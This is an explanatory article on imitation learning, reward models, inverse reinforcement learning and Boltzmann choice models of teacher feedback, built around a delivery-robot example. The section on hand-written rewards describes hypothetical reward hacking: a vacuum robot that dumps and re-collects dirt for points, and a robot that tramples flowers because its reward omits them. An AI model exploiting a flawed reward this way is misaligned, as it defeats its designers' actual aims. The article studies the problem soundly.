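# Imitation learning and learning from feedback as ways of inferring and optimising a teacher's preferences

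## Policies, rewards and two ways of teaching a machine

Imitation learning and learning from feedback are two families of methods for training a machine on human behaviour. In imitation learning, a person performs a task and the machine learns from the recording. In learning from feedback, the machine attempts the task and learns from a person's judgement of the result. Engineers have used imitation learning to steer road vehicles and fly model helicopters. AI companies use both families to turn a language model that only continues the text it receives into an assistant that answers questions.

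Researchers often describe imitation learning and learning from feedback in the same terms. The *teacher*, usually a person but sometimes another program, has preferences. The machine, or *learner*, infers them from the teacher's behaviour and acts to satisfy them. This framing is appealing because a few equations then cover both a car that copies a driver and a chatbot that people rate. But it relies on assumptions about teachers, some of which are plainly false of some teachers.

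### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions. For example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a front door. At each moment the robot is in some *state* (its position, its battery charge, whether it still has the parcel) and takes some *action* (go straight, turn left, hand over the parcel). The action leads to a new state, with some randomness because wheels can slip and gates can be shut.

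A *Markov decision process* is the formal version of this set-up. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it seems, because one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the history matters, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

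The *reward function*, $R(s,a)$, gives a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. Suppose the robot's designer awards 10 points for delivering the parcel and takes off 1 point for every minute the trip takes. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions, here the trip from depot to door, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. A trip of eight minutes along the pavement has a return of 2. The discount factor, $\gamma$, shrinks rewards that arrive later. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so the learner scores higher by finishing sooner. The delivery robot doesn't need a discount factor because it already loses a point every minute.

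A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Together with the world's own probabilities it fixes how likely any trajectory $\tau$ is:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the starting state. Training can change the $\pi$ factors but not the $p$ factors, which describe how the world responds.

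*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that search, by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

In reinforcement learning, the learner receives numerical rewards instead of being shown the right action. These rewards often come late. In chess, the reward comes when the game is over, and the algorithm has to divide the credit among all the moves that led to the result. The learner also has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what rewards they bring, which does little harm in a simulator but is dangerous on a street.

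The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a trajectory is a prompt with its complete answer. The model is the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next token. The reward is not readily available, because there is no obvious way to score an answer about tax law, and scoring one about grief is even harder.

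### Teaching by showing

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations, *behavioural cloning*, needs no reward. For example, while a person drives, a recorder stores the camera images and the person's steering, and a training algorithm then adjusts a network until it predicts the action from the image. ALVINN, a self-driving project at Carnegie Mellon University that dates from 1988, was one of the method's earliest successes. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), ALVINN's network had only 30 by 32 input units, one hidden layer of five units, and 30 output units for the driving actions.

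Nearly forty years later, the method is much the same, but the scale is far larger. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with good answers written by people or other models, and train a language model to predict those answers token by token. The model's input is the text so far instead of a camera image, and its output is the next token instead of a turn of the wheel.

Cloning is attractive because the learner fits the $\pi$ factors in the formula above directly to the recording, so it doesn't need to know how the world responds or act in the world while training. When it does act, a small steering error puts the car slightly off the line that the teacher drove. The recording holds few examples from there, so the next error is likely to be bigger, and the car drifts into places where the recording has no examples. Gammelli and colleagues use the standard name for this,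 *covariate shift*, meaning that the situations the learner meets in use differ from those it trained on. One remedy is to let the learner drive, have the teacher mark the right action for every state it reaches, and train again on the enlarged record. This works well but takes a great deal of the teacher's time.

### Teaching by judging

Some tasks are easier to judge than to perform. Someone who could never fly a helicopter upside down can still see which of two flights was steadier. In a *comparison*, the most common form of judgement, the teacher picks the better of two trajectories or two answers from a language model. In a *rating*, the teacher scores a single attempt, perhaps with just a thumbs up or down. In a *correction*, the teacher changes the attempt, by pushing a robot arm off its path or editing a draft.

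People also give evidence of their preferences without meaning to. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that when someone switches a robot off in a panic, the robot can reasonably infer that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. They also treat a row of shoes at an entrance as evidence that somebody in the house cares about keeping them lined up, since someone had to arrange them.

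Unlike a demonstration, a judgement does not show the right action. A teacher may prefer answer A to answer B even when neither is worth copying, so developers need a way to turn judgements into a training signal. They usually use a *reward model*, a network that predicts the reward the teacher's judgements imply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

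A machine can learn from both demonstrations and judgements. AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy to play Go using human games, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Developers of language models commonly do something similar, starting with supervised fine-tuning and then training on judgements.

### Why not write the reward down?

An engineer could instead write a reward function by hand. This works for a board game, because the rules define a win. Elsewhere, a hand-written reward tends to leave out things the designer wants, as the delivery robot example shows.

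Suppose the pavement route to the front door takes eight minutes and a short cut through a neighbour's flowerbed takes five. Under the designer's reward, the pavement is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and the flowerbed is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot goes through the flowers. The robot has maximised its reward correctly. The designer tested it in a car park with no flowers, and so did not think to include them in the reward.

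The designer can add a penalty for crossing flowerbeds, but has to choose its size. A penalty of 1 changes nothing, since the short cut still earns 4. Any penalty above 3 keeps the robot on the pavement in this case. The designer also needs penalties for wet cement, sleeping dogs and picnics, and each has to make sense relative to all the others. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng use driving as an example of a task where this weighing is hard. Drivers balance goals such as going fast, keeping their distance and staying in lane, but it may be difficult to write down exactly how they trade these off, even though they do it routinely.

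An optimiser makes the effects of errors in the reward worse, because it finds policies that exploit them. A common example is a vacuum robot that earns a point for every load of dirt it picks up. Its highest-scoring policy is to keep emptying the bag onto the floor and picking the dirt up again.

So it makes sense to infer the reward from what people do and choose. Jeon and colleagues also treat the hand-written reward as behaviour. On this view, the designer's "10 points, less the minutes" is good evidence about what they want in car parks, but rather weak evidence about flowers.

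### From behaviour back to objective

Inferring an objective from behaviour is an old idea. Osa and colleagues credit the control theorist Kalman with inverse optimal control in 1964. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (1998) proposed the reinforcement learning version in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward, *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that the observed behaviour is assumed to approximately maximise.

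A page on the discussion forum LessWrong lists Russell's motives. One was scientific, because nobody can see the reward function of a person or an animal, so a method for reconstructing it would be useful. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. Another motive was practical, since a machine that learns a task from a demonstrator may do better if it first works out what the demonstrator wants.

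*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. It also gives three algorithms for finding a reward function, two of which require the observer to know the teacher's entire policy. The set always contains more than one function, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. Optimality alone therefore cannot identify what the teacher wants, so later methods add a rule for choosing among the candidates. Maximum-entropy methods, for instance, select the explanation that fits the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible.

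Recovering a teacher's objective is more complicated than cloning the teacher's behaviour, but the objective can apply in situations the teacher never demonstrated. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from a human driver's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the driver never visited. A learner that recovers the driver's objective may find that the driver prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and that preference applies to every road in the city. It also applies to a different vehicle, for which the driver's exact route might be a poor one. Researchers have used this approach on four-legged robots, recovering a cost function for footsteps from demonstrations so that the robot could plan its steps on terrain the demonstrations had not covered.

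### The procedure in three steps

Stripped of particular algorithms, the inverse approach comes to this:

1. Assume how the teacher's behaviour depends on an objective.
2. Infer the objective from the behaviour.
3. Find a policy that does well by the inferred objective.

In the flowerbed example, a teacher drives the robot along the pavement, which takes eight minutes, instead of taking the five-minute short cut across the flowers. The first step is to assume that the teacher always takes the best route, and that a route is worth 10 minus its length in minutes, minus an unknown penalty $w$ if it crosses flowers. The second step is to infer $w$ from the teacher's choice. The pavement must be at least as good as the short cut, so 2 ≥ 5 − $w$, and $w$ is at least 3. The third step is to plan routes with such a penalty, which keeps the robot off the flowers, even in streets the teacher never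 visited.

The teacher could have supplied the same inequality by watching both trips and saying that the trip on the pavement was better. Showing and judging are in this sense two sources of the same kind of evidence.

The example also shows what can go wrong. One trip shows only that $w$ is at least 3. If roadworks stretch the pavement route to twenty minutes, its value falls to −10. A robot with $w$ = 4 then cuts through the flowerbed, which is worth 1, while a robot with $w$ = 400 goes the long way round. The teacher's single trip is consistent with both values. Worse, the inference depends entirely on the first step. If the teacher did not know about the short cut, or always takes the pavement out of habit, the trip shows nothing about flowers, and the learner cannot tell. In practice, researchers relax the assumption that the teacher always picks the best option. The most common replacement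 is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, under which the teacher can pick any option but is more likely to pick better ones.

Many researchers hold that the three steps describe not just inverse reinforcement learning but also behavioural cloning and preference-based training, each under particular assumptions about the teacher. The claim is easy to believe for preference-based training, because the reward model is an explicit inferred objective that a separate stage of training optimises.

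Cloning fits a policy to demonstrations by maximum likelihood, without using a reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that this is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over a specially chosen set of reward functions. In that set, the reward for an action is $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is a candidate policy and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The objective also includes a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for the entropy, or randomness, of the optimiser's choices. The proof assumes little beyond bounded logarithms.

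A reward of that form only restates the policy. For the delivery robot, it would assign a high number to turning left at the depot because the teacher tends to turn left there, and it would include nothing about minutes or flowers. When the roadworks arrive, this reward is no more help than the clone was. One can therefore accept the theorem and still doubt that a clone has learned what its teacher wants in any sense that would hold when conditions change.

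A second reason for care is that deriving a training method from assumptions about the teacher shows that the assumptions are sufficient to justify it, but they may not be necessary. Cloning also makes sense as a way of predicting what the teacher will do next, and it would work on a teacher who had no objective.

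## How a teacher's choice becomes evidence about an objective

When the teacher drove the delivery robot along the pavement, the learner inferred that the penalty $w$ for crossing flowers had to be at least 3. If the learner treats such inequalities as certain, one wrong turning by the teacher may make it rule out the true value of $w$ for good. When the teacher can make mistakes, the learner does better to calculate how probable the observed choice would be under each candidate reward function and shift its belief towards the candidates that make the choice more probable.

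Jeon and colleagues work out that probability in the same way for ten kinds of behaviour, from demonstrations to the state in which people leave a room. They call any kind of behaviour that fits this method a *reward-rational choice*.

### The recipe

The inference starts with the options the teacher could have picked, called the *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$. Sometimes the set is explicit, as when a screen shows two videos of a robot and the teacher clicks on the better one. More often nobody lists the options, and the learner has to assume what they were. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the choice set has two members.

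A reward function assigns numbers to trajectories, but many of a teacher's options, such as the instruction "Keep off the grass" or a shove, are not trajectories and so have no return. The *grounding function* $\psi$ therefore maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, either one trajectory or a probability distribution over several.

The Boltzmann choice rule then gives the probability that the teacher picks option $c$:

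$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, R(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, R(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

$R(\psi(c))$ is the return of the trajectory that $c$ stands for, or the average return if $c$ stands for several. $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. The teacher picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always picks the best option when $\beta$ is large. The odds between two options depend on the difference between their returns, so the teacher makes mistakes that lose a lot of return less often than mistakes that lose a little.

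Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the reward function:

$$P(R \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C})\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(c \mid R', \mathcal{C})\,P(R')}$$

$P(R)$ is the learner's belief about the reward function $R$ before it sees the choice. The denominator sums over every candidate reward function, and there are usually too many to compute this exactly. Researchers either approximate the sum or look only for the reward function that makes the teacher's choices most probable.

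In the flowerbed example, the pavement is worth 2 and the short cut is worth $5 - w$. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that the teacher takes the pavement is 0.05 if $w = 0$, 0.5 if $w = 3$, 0.73 if $w = 4$, and almost 1 if $w = 400$. Seeing the teacher take the pavement therefore makes a low penalty improbable but does not rule it out.

The rule can also distinguish $w = 4$ from $w = 400$, which the inequality could not. A teacher with $w = 4$ would take the short cut on about one trip in four, so ten pavement trips in a row favour 400 over 4 by about 23 to 1. But this assumes that $\beta = 1$. A teacher with $w = 4$ and $\beta = 10$ would also take the pavement nearly every time.

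As $\beta$ grows, the probability of every option short of the best goes to zero. The choice of $c^*$ then implies

$$R(\psi(c^*)) \ge R(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } \mathcal{C},$$

which is the flowerbed inequality again. Many older methods use this version, in which each choice cuts away part of the set of reward functions that still fit.

### Where the choice rule comes from

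The formula is much older than its use in robotics. In 1952 the statisticians Bradley and Terry modelled paired comparisons by giving each item a positive strength, so that an item's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength. The psychologist Luce extended this in 1959 to choices among any number of options. If the strength of an option is $\exp(\beta R)$, Luce's rule is the Boltzmann rule. Under Luce's rule, adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two.

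Jeon and colleagues add a derivation of their own. It begins with Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, which means that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose that on average the teacher's choices fall short of the best available reward by an amount $\varepsilon$. Many probability distributions over the options have that average. To avoid smuggling in further assumptions, take the one with the highest entropy:

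$$\max_P \; -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c P(c)\,R(\psi(c)) = \max_c R(\psi(c)) - \varepsilon$$

Attaching a multiplier $\beta$ to the constraint on reward and setting the derivative with respect to each $P(c)$ to zero gives $\log P(c) = \beta R(\psi(c)) + \text{constant}$, which is the Boltzmann rule. The shortfall $\varepsilon$ determines $\beta$. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.42 gives $\beta = 1$. A shortfall of 1 gives $\beta = 0$, because a random choice earns 1 on average. A larger shortfall gives a negative $\beta$, which describes a teacher who tends to pick the worse options.

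This justifies the rule for a learner that knows only the teacher's average shortfall, but it doesn't show that people choose this way. A NeurIPS reviewer of Jeon and colleagues' paper asked for evidence of how well the rule fits, since the entire framework rests on it.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The choice set for a demonstration is every trajectory the teacher could have produced, while for a comparison it is the two trajectories shown. In both cases each option is itself a trajectory, so demonstrations and comparisons differ only in the choice set, but that difference can matter a great deal.

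Suppose the delivery robot can take route 1 along the pavement, route 2 along the main road, or route 3 through a park. The learner considers two hypotheses. If the teacher dislikes the park, the routes are worth 2, 1 and 0. If the teacher loves it, they are worth 2, 1 and 3. The learner gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and assumes $\beta = 1$.

| Hypothesis | | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
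|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher dislikes the park | Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | Chance of demonstrating it | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Teacher loves the park | Reward | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| | Chance of demonstrating it | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

The teacher demonstrates route 1. A teacher who dislikes the park demonstrates this route with probability 0.665, and one who loves it does so with probability 0.245. The learner's belief that the teacher dislikes the park rises to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.73.

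Suppose instead the learner shows the teacher routes 1 and 2, and the teacher prefers route 1. Under either hypothesis the probability of that answer is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, so the belief stays at 0.50.

The hypotheses differ only in the value they give route 3. Demonstrating route 1 is evidence that the teacher does not love the park, because a teacher who loved it would be unlikely to pass over route 3. Comparing routes 1 and 2 gives no such evidence, because route 3 was not an option. Luce's property implies the same, since the odds of choosing route 1 over route 2 are $e$ to 1 whatever the park is worth.

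A comparison can be stronger evidence than a demonstration. If the teacher prefers route 1 to route 3, the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.27, and the belief rises to 0.77, which is higher than it was after the demonstration.

The inference from the demonstration also depends on the assumption that the teacher considered route 3. If the teacher thought the park was shut, they were choosing between only two routes, and the learner's belief should have stayed at 0.50. Jeon and colleagues describe this as the general trade-off with implicit choice sets, where the teacher searches through options that nobody could list, but the learner may be wrong about what those options were.

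Implicit choice sets are also hard to compute with. A city trip with 30 left-or-right junctions has more than a billion possible routes, and the denominator of the choice rule sums over all of them. One way around this is to treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one per state, among the available actions. The value of an action is then $Q^*(s,a)$, the highest expected return the teacher could get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) models demonstrations this way. This shortens the sum, but the learner needs $Q^*$ for each candidate reward, and computing that exactly means solving a reinforcement learning problem.

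Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, shrink the choice set instead. They assume only that a demonstration is better than the learner's own attempts, so the sum runs over trajectories already stored. In four simulated tasks with simulated teachers, their method beat the usual approach of training on demonstrations first and then on comparisons. The assumption fails once the learner performs as well as its teacher.

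### Less obvious choices

In Jeon and colleagues' other cases, it is harder to work out what the options were and what each option stands for. The table gives their answers for the main types of behaviour.

| What the teacher does | Choice set | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates | Every trajectory the teacher could have produced | That trajectory |
| Compares | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
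| Corrects, by pushing the robot | Every push the teacher could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is. Nothing: it carries on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the teacher might have given | A random trajectory from those that obey it |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training when it optimises that function |
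| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the teacher expected |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | A random past course of action that ends in that state |

A correction is hard to interpret because a push lasts a moment and moves the robot's arm a few centimetres, while the reward is defined over the whole trajectory. The grounding therefore spreads the push along the path, keeping both ends fixed, and the learner compares the resulting path with those that other pushes would have produced. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds a kind of correction in which the person changes the scene instead of moving the robot.

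A teacher who switches off a delivery robot gives up the delivery. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the stop is evidence about what the robot was going to do, because the teacher must have thought that letting it continue would be worse than the parcel never arriving. In Baur and colleagues' model, the teacher is more likely to stop the robot the more mistakes it has already made, so the stop is evidence about its past behaviour. A learner with the wrong model could attribute the stop to the wrong part of the trip.

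Instructions show why the options a teacher rejected matter. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a teacher who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The instruction is therefore less probable under a reward function that favours standing still, and the learner's belief in that reward function falls. Linguists call this *pragmatic* reasoning. The learner also has to know which trajectories obey a sentence, which is itself a hard problem. Another NeurIPS referee questioned the assumption that all obedient trajectories are equally likely, because "prefer to avoid water" calls for weighting trajectories rather than sorting them into obedient and disobedient.

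For a hand-written reward, the grounding is the robot's behaviour in the training environment. In the designer's car park, the written reward is equally probable under every value of $w$, so the learner's belief about $w$ does not change. A robot that reasons this way stays uncertain about flowers and can be careful around them.

Experiments have found that people reward or punish a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected, so a learner should not treat their +1 and −1 as the reward itself. A teacher who expected the robot to fall over may give +1 for a clumsy walk. The learner should then conclude only that the clumsy walk was better than a fall.

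### Combining evidence

A robot may receive demonstrations in training, corrections once it is at work, and an occasional hand on the off switch. Jeon and colleagues combine them by multiplying the likelihoods, each with its own choice set, grounding and reliability:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, R(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\big(\beta_i\, R(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

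In the three-route example, a demonstration of route 1 multiplies the odds that the teacher dislikes the park by 2.7, and a comparison in which route 1 beats route 3 multiplies them by 3.3. Together they make the odds 8.9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. If the values of $\beta_i$ are right, nobody has to decide by hand how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

Multiplying is valid only if the choices are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given the reward function, seeing one choice would not help the learner predict the next. Suppose a teacher takes route 1 ten times out of habit. The formula counts these trips as ten independent choices and raises the odds to about 22,000 to 1, although they provide little more evidence than one trip.

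In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm must balance efficiency against keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They began with a hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes. Many other weightings of the three goals behaved just as well in those scenes but badly in two test scenes. An improved trajectory from the teacher ruled out some of them, and one comparison ruled out more. After that, every remaining weighting produced the right motion in all four scenes.

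Baur and colleagues turned the product into an algorithm that works with neural networks. One network estimates the reward of each action and how uncertain that estimate is, and separate formulas link the estimate to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. They tested the algorithm on six simulated tasks, using program-generated feedback. Learning from all four types of feedback gave the best or nearly the best result in four tasks. In a lunar lander simulation, though, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and the combination scored 93.5, on a scale where 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward.

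The combined learner in those tests also had more data in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount of feedback, mixtures still matched or beat the best single type on the continuous-control tasks. On the small grid worlds, using one informative type for all the feedback often beat a mixture. Brown and colleagues also found no single best mixture, and demonstrations alone did best on two of their four tasks. So the theory implies that more evidence helps, but not that a mixture beats an equal amount of the right single type.

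### The choice of feedback as evidence

Conditional independence also fails when the teacher can choose how to give feedback. If the off switch is the only control, pressing it shows only that the teacher preferred stopping to carrying on. If the teacher could also have pushed the robot onto a better path, pressing the switch suggests that no push would have been good enough.

Jeon and colleagues call this decision a *meta-choice* and model it with the same rule. The teacher first picks a type of feedback, a choice with its own reliability $\beta_0$, and then picks an option within that type. They tested this with a simulated teacher who could either correct a robot or switch it off in a grid world containing a goal and lava.

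In one layout every correction led through lava, so the teacher usually switched the robot off. A learner that took account of the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that ignored them. In the other layout a correction was the better option, so the teacher's decision not to switch the robot off was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts the learner that modelled this meta-choice between correcting the robot and switching it off lost less reward in new environments, and its advantage grew with $\beta_0$.

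Inferring a teacher's preferences from the type of feedback they choose can backfire. When a simulated teacher picked the type at random, a learner that treated the choice as meaningful ended up with badly distorted beliefs. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore this choice if the teacher seems to make it poorly. This seems a real concern with human teachers, who may press the off switch because it is the nearest button.

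### Choosing the next question

The learner can also decide which feedback to ask for. The usual criterion is *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer would change the learner's belief:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R,\,c}\left[\log \frac{P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}_i)}{\sum_{R'} P(c \mid R', \mathcal{C}_i)\,P(R')}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability of an answer under one reward function divided by its average probability under all the reward functions the learner still thinks possible. If each answer's probability is the same under all of these reward functions, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learner gains no information about the reward function by asking the question.

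In the three-route example, the learner is undecided between two hypotheses, so finding out for certain which is true would give it 1 bit of information. Asking the teacher to compare routes 1 and 2 gives no information, while comparing route 3 with either of the others gives 0.30 bits. A demonstration gives 0.28 bits, which is more than the 0.20-bit average for a comparison picked at random but less than a well-chosen comparison gives. The learner can choose a good comparison only because it already knows that its uncertainty is about the park.

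This suggests starting with demonstrations and switching to comparisons later, and Jeon and colleagues' experiments support that order. They simulated a flawless teacher in eight grid worlds, four for teaching and four for testing, where the reward depended on the colour of each cell. At each of ten steps, the learner asked for whichever type of feedback would leave the smallest set of possible reward functions. Demonstrations were better early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. The mixture ended with less lost reward than demonstrations alone, and reached that level in fewer steps than comparisons alone.

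*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, with a Boltzmann teacher, collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons by information gain yields at least as much information as the reverse order. This is because the learner can tailor its comparisons to what the demonstrations left unclear, but the teacher doesn't tailor demonstrations to the comparisons.

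Information gain is easy to compute when there are few possible answers, as with comparisons and stops. For demonstrations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) approximates it by sampling a few demonstrations for each candidate reward. Information gain is also an average, so maximising it can select a question that is usually useful but sometimes useless. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes the cautious alternative of asking for the feedback with the largest guaranteed gain, whatever the answer.

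Neither criterion includes the teacher's time. One of the NeurIPS referees objected that some types of feedback take people more effort than others. Jeon and colleagues say that this effort is simple to include in the formula. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does so with a selection rule that accounts for both the effort each format takes and the chance that the person will answer in it.

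### Choosing where to teach

In some environments, no question to the teacher would help. In a car park without flowers, for example, no trip crushes any flowers, so the teacher's comparisons between trips reveal nothing about $w$.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top \Phi(\tau)$, where $\Phi(\tau)$ records how much of each feature trajectory $\tau$ contains. With a perfectly reliable teacher, every piece of feedback becomes an inequality,

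$$\theta^\top\big(\Phi(\tau^+) - \Phi(\tau^-)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\tau^+$ is the better trajectory. If the trajectories in one environment never differ in some direction, the learner can change the weights in that direction as much as it likes without breaking any inequality. Should trajectories in a second environment differ in that direction, some wrong reward function will fit all possible feedback from the first environment and fail in the second.

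They also show that, within one environment, unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or stops do. Suppose the learner has to decide whether the rewards for the three routes are (2, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 1). A perfect teacher would always demonstrate route 1 in either case, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two, but a single comparison of routes 2 and 3 can. The proof assumes that the environment contains at least one such ordering that the other types of feedback can't reveal.

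With little feedback, demonstrations narrow down the reward more than comparisons do, because a demonstration implies many inequalities while a comparison implies one. In Larian and colleagues' test environment, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards at every budget from 1 to 20 queries. Comparisons came close at about 15 queries but did not overtake them, so the crossover that the theory predicts lies beyond the budgets tested.

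Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), chooses environments and feedback together. It first lists every distinct inequality that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It then picks environments one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most uncovered inequalities. Within the chosen environments, it picks individual demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or stops in the same greedy way.

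Larian and colleagues compared HSCOT with a teacher who spread the same number of queries at random, using two sets of 50 small grid worlds and holding back ten worlds from each. HSCOT's learners lost no reward in the held-back worlds of one set, whichever type of feedback they used, and almost none in those of the other set, which contained lava. The random teacher's learners lost reward in both sets. In the lava worlds, they learned more from random stops than from random comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random trips seldom differ in how much lava they touch.

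HSCOT assumes an ideal teacher that knows the true reward, never makes a mistake, and can work out in advance what each piece of feedback would reveal. A learner choosing its own questions has none of these advantages. The environment still limits what such a learner can find out, because however carefully the robot chose its questions in the car park, it would not learn the teacher's preferences about flowers.

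### What the formalism does not cover

Jeon and colleagues say that their formalism will not apply to every type of feedback, but they don't list the exceptions. Brown and colleagues name several. A single choice cannot express a ranking of five demonstrations, a tie for best, or a demonstration of what *not* to do. Their remedy is to use several choices at once, which extends the formalism more than it refutes it. To encode a ranking, for instance, the teacher picks each item from a set containing that item and everything ranked below it.

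Star ratings are harder to model as Boltzmann choices, since "four stars" doesn't stand for a particular trajectory. Baur and colleagues model a rating as meaning that the teacher's noisy impression of the return fell between two thresholds, which the learner has to estimate. They still multiply the rating's likelihood by those of the other observations. Combining evidence therefore requires a probability for each observation under each reward function, but that probability need not come from a Boltzmann choice.

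Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the teacher may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. They leave open whose preferences the robot should learn when a designer, an owner and the neighbours want different things. The formulas assume that all the choices reflect a single reward function. Suppose two members of a household choose equally often, and one always picks the pavement while the other always picks the short cut. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty that best fits their combined choices is $w = 3$, which makes the two routes equally good even though each person consistently prefers one of them.

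## Recovering a reward from demonstrations and optimising it

Since many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, each method for recovering one needs a way of coping with those it cannot rule out.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng found that a learner can do as well as its teacher without settling which reward function is right. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the average totals of those features along its trajectories:

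$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The policy's expected return is then $\theta^\top \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under every $\theta$. If the robot's trips take as long as the teacher's on average and cross as many flowerbeds, the robot does as well as the teacher, however much the teacher cares about flowers. If the weight vector $\theta$ has length at most 1 and the two policies' feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

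Abbeel and Ng's method, *apprenticeship learning*, looks for such a match in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

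Suppose the features are minutes taken and flowerbeds crossed, with no discounting. The robot can take the short cut, with totals (5, 1), the pavement (8, 0) or a long detour (20, 0). The teacher takes the pavement and the robot starts with the short cut. The first weights are the teacher's totals minus the robot's, (3, −1), so the reward is 3 points for every minute and −1 for every flowerbed. This reward wrongly favours slow trips, so its best policy is the detour.

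In a simpler version of step 2, the learner compares the teacher with the closest mixture of the short cut and the detour. The new weights are about (−0.05, −0.80), so each minute now lowers the reward, and crossing a flowerbed lowers it as much as 15 minutes do. The best route is now the pavement, its totals match the teacher's, and the loop stops.

The figure of 15 minutes depends on which routes were available. It would have been 25 minutes if the detour had taken 30, and the teacher's trip shows only that the true figure is at least 3 minutes. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the teacher's reward, and that their guarantee covers only how well the learner performs.

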